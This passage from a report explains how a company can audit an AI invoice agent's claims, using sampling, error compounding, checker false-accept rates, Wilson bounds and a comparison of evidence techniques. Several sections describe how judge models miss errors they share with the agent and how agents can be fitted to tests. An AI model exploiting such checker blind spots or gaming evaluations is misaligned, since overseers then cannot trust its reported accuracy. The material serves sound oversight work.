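A companion draft, Rule 901(c), deals with suspected AI forgeries. If one side produced enough evidence that a screenshot was an AI fabrication, the other side would have to show that it was more likely authentic than not, a higher standard than courts usually apply to authenticity. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's texts, has proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge, including inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the chain of custody and a missing original file. A complete capture record would help a company answer all three.

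### Sampling claims and scoring each link

Even without a new rule, a company can collect the evidence that the draft describes. An audit of the invoice agent could work like this:

1. Sort the month's claims by the four levels of consequence that the gate uses. Audit every claim at level 4 and a random sample at each of the others, with a larger share at level 3 than at levels 1 and 2.
2. Open the capture record behind each claim, recompute the hash, and confirm that the image, time and address are there.
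3. Compare the source with a record that its sender doesn't control.
4. Have someone who hasn't seen the agent's reading transcribe the evidence from the image.
5. Check that the cited region contains this evidence.
6. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim, before looking at any judge model's verdict.
7. If the agent claims to have completed something, look up the result in the bank's records.

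The auditor marks each step "pass", "fail" or "can't tell". A step with a missing screenshot gets "can't tell", which should count against the system because the company kept records so that someone could check the steps.

This sample has a higher share of high-consequence claims than an ordinary month, so its overall error rate needs adjusting. Suppose 90% of a month's claims are routine and 10% concern payments, and the auditor checks 50 of each. If five routine claims and one payment claim are wrong, the sample's error rate is 6%, but the estimate for the whole month is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%.

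One mistake can also lower several scores. If the agent misreads the total, the result of its comparison with the order will be wrong too, even if it compared the two figures correctly. Rosset and colleagues encountered these cascading errors when designing their verifier, and wrote its criteria so that an early mistake isn't penalised again at every later step. An auditor can do the same by judging the comparison as if the agent had read the total correctly.

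They also score the agent's work separately from whether it achieved the goal. An agent that reaches a login page but has no password can get full marks for its work even though the task failed. The same should apply to an agent that stops at an illegible account number and asks for a clean copy. If the audit counted that as a failure, developers would have a reason to build agents that guess.

Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, scored each stage of a system that searches phone data for evidence. Of the 42 items the model extracted, 40 were correct. After merging, 24 of 26 records were correct, as were 68 of the 72 connections between them. These samples are small, so two errors in 42 are compatible with a true error rate from about 1% to 16%.

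Khatiwala and colleagues also report that the system found 100% of the relevant items, but their calculation assumes that it missed none. An audit that checks only the agent's claims has the same weakness, because it won't catch a credit note that the agent never mentions. The auditor should therefore also read some invoices independently and list what the agent should have reported.

### How errors compound

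A claim is sound only if every link behind it holds. If errors at different links are independent, the share of sound claims is the product of the separate success rates:

share sound = capture × reading × location × support

Suppose the program captures the right screen 99.9% of the time, the agent reads it correctly 98% of the time, the citation marks the right place 90% of the time, and the evidence supports the claim 95% of the time. Then about 84% of claims are sound (0.999 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.837).

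Errors often occur together, since a bad scan can cause both a misread digit and a misplaced box. If they overlapped as much as possible, 90% of claims would be sound, which is the pass rate of the least reliable step. That share would fall to 82.9% if they never overlapped, because the failure rates would add up to 17.1%. The auditor can avoid assuming independence by counting how many sampled claims pass every step.

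The separate rates are still useful for deciding what to fix. Perfect capture would raise the share of sound claims by only about 0.1 percentage points. Raising citation accuracy from 90% to 98% would bring that share to about 91%.

Some of the other 16% of claims may still be correct. For example, an agent may report the right total but misplace the box, so a reviewer can't confirm the total from the citation. The problem grows when a decision depends on several claims. If a payment depends on five claims and their errors are independent, all five are sound only about 41% of the time.

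### What gets past an imperfect checker

Suppose 10% of the agent's claims are unsupported. A checker catches 90% of those but also wrongly rejects 5% of the supported claims. For 1,000 claims, the numbers are:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Supported claims | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| All claims | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

Of the 865 accepted claims, 10 are unsupported, or about 1.2%. The general formula is:

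unsupported share of accepted claims = u(1 − c) / [u(1 − c) + (1 − u)(1 − r)]

u is the share of claims that are unsupported before checking, c is the share of those that the checker catches, and r is the share of supported claims that it wrongly rejects. The top of the fraction counts the unsupported claims that the checker accepts, and the bottom counts all the claims it accepts.

The result depends heavily on u. If a batch of poor scans raises u to 30%, 4.3% of the claims the same checker accepts are unsupported. If u is 1%, about 0.1% of accepted claims are unsupported, but roughly 85% of rejected claims are supported.

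A checker can also accept few unsupported claims but create a lot of extra work by rejecting good ones. On the runs graded by outside annotators, Rosset and colleagues' verifier accepted 8% of failures and rejected 31% of successes. Those rates apply to whole runs. If a checker had the same rates for individual claims, 1.3% of the claims it accepted would be unsupported, almost the same as in the table, but it would reject 279 of the 900 good claims instead of 45.

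Vendors sometimes report only how often a judge agrees with human reviewers. On these 1,000 claims, a judge that accepted everything would agree with a perfect reviewer 90% of the time but miss all 100 claims that should be rejected. A company should therefore ask for c and r separately.

### How many claims to audit

Finding no errors in 50 claims doesn't mean that the error rate is zero. Wilson's method, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, gives a range of true error rates that are reasonably compatible with a sample. Its upper limit is:

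upper limit = [p + z²/(2n) + z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, p is the sample's error rate, n is the number of claims checked, and z sets the confidence level (1.96 for a 95% range). The upper limit is the highest true error rate for which the sample's rate would be within 1.96 standard errors. A standard error is the typical random variation between samples of that size.

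If the auditor finds no errors, p is 0 and the formula becomes much simpler:

upper limit = z² / (n + z²)

To get a limit of 0.5%, the company needs n = 1.96² × (1/0.005 − 1), or about 765 claims. If the true error rate were 0.5%, an auditor would have only about a 2% chance of finding no errors in a random sample of that size. A single error increases the number needed by almost half:

| Upper limit for the error rate | Claims needed if there are no errors | Approximate number if there is one error |
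|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 110 |
| 1% | 381 | 560 |
| 0.5% | 765 | 1,130 |
| 0.1% | 3,838 | 5,660 |

The auditor has to count only the cases in which the error could have occurred. Zhang and colleagues tested their gate on 200 tasks, and it let no unsafe action through. They report an upper limit of 2.67% on the failure rate. The formula gives 1.9% for n = 200, but their figure corresponds to n = 140, the number of unsafe tasks. That is the right number to use because the other 60 tasks couldn't have produced a failure. Likewise, an audit of misread account numbers should count only claims that contain an account number.

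The claims also have to be reasonably independent. Taking five claims from each of 153 invoices gives 765 claims, but one bad scan could make all five wrong, so this sample provides less information than one claim from each of 765 invoices. If the company changes the model, it has to start the count again.

The checker's error rates are uncertain too. If staff plant 100 unsupported claims and the checker misses ten, the 95% range for its miss rate is about 6% to 17%. At a 17% miss rate, about 2% of accepted claims would be unsupported, instead of the 1.2% in the example.

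### Which techniques meet which requirements

In the table below, a state check means reading the result from files, databases or the bank's records after the agent acts. Signed credentials include Content Credentials and signed PDFs.

| Requirement | Region citation | Support judge | State check | Evidence certificates | Signed credentials | Hash-linked log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity: nobody has altered the evidence | No: someone could replace the image under the box | No: it accepts the files it receives | Partly: a fresh reading avoids altered copies | Partly: only if they include the file's hash | Yes: an edit to protected content breaks the signature | Yes: if an outsider holds a recent hash |
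| Authenticity of source | No: an agent can cite a forgery precisely | No: it compares the claim only with the evidence supplied | Yes: for data read directly from the bank | Partly: labels separate trusted from untrusted sources | Partly: they identify the signer, who may be wrong | No: it can store a forgery |
| Faithful reading | Partly: it shows where to compare | Partly: only if the judge sees the image | Yes: for stored fields, which need no OCR | Partly: two readers can share a bad scan | No: they cover the file and not the transcript | No: it preserves misreadings too |
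| Traceability | Yes: it leads to the exact place | Partly: only if it lists its evidence | Partly: only if the program saves the query and result | Yes: each gives a source, region and time | Partly: they give the file's history and not the claim's | Partly: events also need links to claims |
| Support | No: a real quotation may be irrelevant | Yes: this is its purpose, though it makes mistakes | Yes: for claims about results | Yes: for the conditions on the list | No: they don't cover the agent's claim | No: the order of events doesn't establish support |
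| Known error rate | Partly: CiteVQA measures it, but not on invoice scans | Partly: EVIDENT measures it on public websites | Partly: VeriCUA measures it on other software | Partly: the tests were small and constructed | Partly: forging a signature is very hard, but nobody knows how many signed statements are false | Partly: detection of edits is nearly certain, but missing entries are uncounted |
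| Independent repetition | Yes: anyone with the image can read the region | Partly: a second run may give another verdict | Partly: the data may have changed since | Partly: others can recheck stored images but not the original visit | Yes: other software can verify the signature | Yes: anyone with the log can recompute the hashes |

Combining techniques fills most of the gaps. For example, a signed PDF, a region citation and a support judge together cover integrity, traceability and support. But every technique only partly meets the requirement for a known error rate. No combination can fully meet it without an audit, because nobody has measured these techniques on this company's invoices.

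### When the judge shares the agent's blind spots

The 90% catch rate in the earlier example is useful only if it applies to the mistakes the agent makes. Staff who plant errors plant the kinds they can think of, such as a changed digit. A judge built on the same model as the agent may catch those and still accept the agent's own errors, because it misreads the same smudge or makes the same wrong assumption. If the judge catches only half of the agent's own errors, 50 of the 100 unsupported claims get through and make up 5.5% of the accepted claims.

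A judge from another company may help, but it isn't fully independent, since developers train their models on much of the same public material.

To detect shared errors, people have to grade some of the claims that the judge accepted, because those include the errors that both models missed. Many companies would review only the rejected claims, since those are already waiting for a decision. If 1.2% of accepted claims are unsupported, a random sample of 400 should contain about five. Finding 20 would suggest that the judge is much worse at catching the agent's real errors than the planted ones.

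### When the benchmark differs from the job

A judge can do well in one test and poorly in another. Rosset and colleagues recount that WebVoyager's judge originally agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks, about as often as people agreed with each other. When Rosset and colleagues tested it on their own runs, it marked at least 45% of the failures as successes. The first number measures agreement across all tasks, the second measures errors on failures alone, and they come from different model versions. Still, a buyer who saw only the 85.3% would have had little warning that the judge could pass so many failures.

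Invoices differ from benchmark tasks in ways that affect every link. They may be faint scans or use a foreign number format, and the sender may have a reason to deceive. The mix of invoices also changes when a department takes on 50 new suppliers or receives invoices from a new scanner, and the department should then repeat part of the audit. It should also report results by type of document, because an average of 99% could consist of 99.9% on clean PDFs and 90% on scans, if about one document in eleven is a scan.

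Before relying on a benchmark, the department can compare a few dozen of its own documents with the benchmark's. It should look at image quality, languages, length and the share of documents that contain errors. If the benchmark has no scans, its score doesn't show how well the agent reads them.

### The cost in time and money

Staff time is likely to be the largest cost of an audit. If tracing one claim takes six minutes and staff cost €40 an hour, checking 765 claims takes about 77 hours and costs about €3,060. Lowering the limit from 0.5% to 0.1% raises this to 384 hours and over €15,000. That may be worthwhile for account numbers, where one error can cost more than the whole audit, but not for the technician's name. The department can spread the sample over several months, as long as the agent stays the same.

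Wrong rejections take up time every month. At six minutes each, the 135 rejected claims in the table would take 13.5 hours to review. The checker with the other verifier's error rates would reject 371 claims, which would take about 37 hours.

Building a good checker also takes skill. An expert needed three weeks and 32 experiments to develop Rosset and colleagues' verifier. The researchers gave the same job to an AI research agent, which finished in about a day and reached roughly 70% of the expert's quality. The agent made mostly small, cautious changes and missed some of the design ideas that had helped most. But when it started from the expert's best version, it improved that version further. A company could therefore have people who know its invoices write the criteria, and use an AI system to refine them.

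The first audit reduces the work needed for later ones, because it produces a stored image and a human-checked answer for each claim. When the company considers a new model, it can run the model on those images and automatically compare its readings with the checked answers. The company should withhold some of these cases from the developers who tune the agent, because they may otherwise fit it to the test. The company can't use stored images to test whether the new model clicks the right button on a live website, so part of every new audit still has to use fresh invoices.
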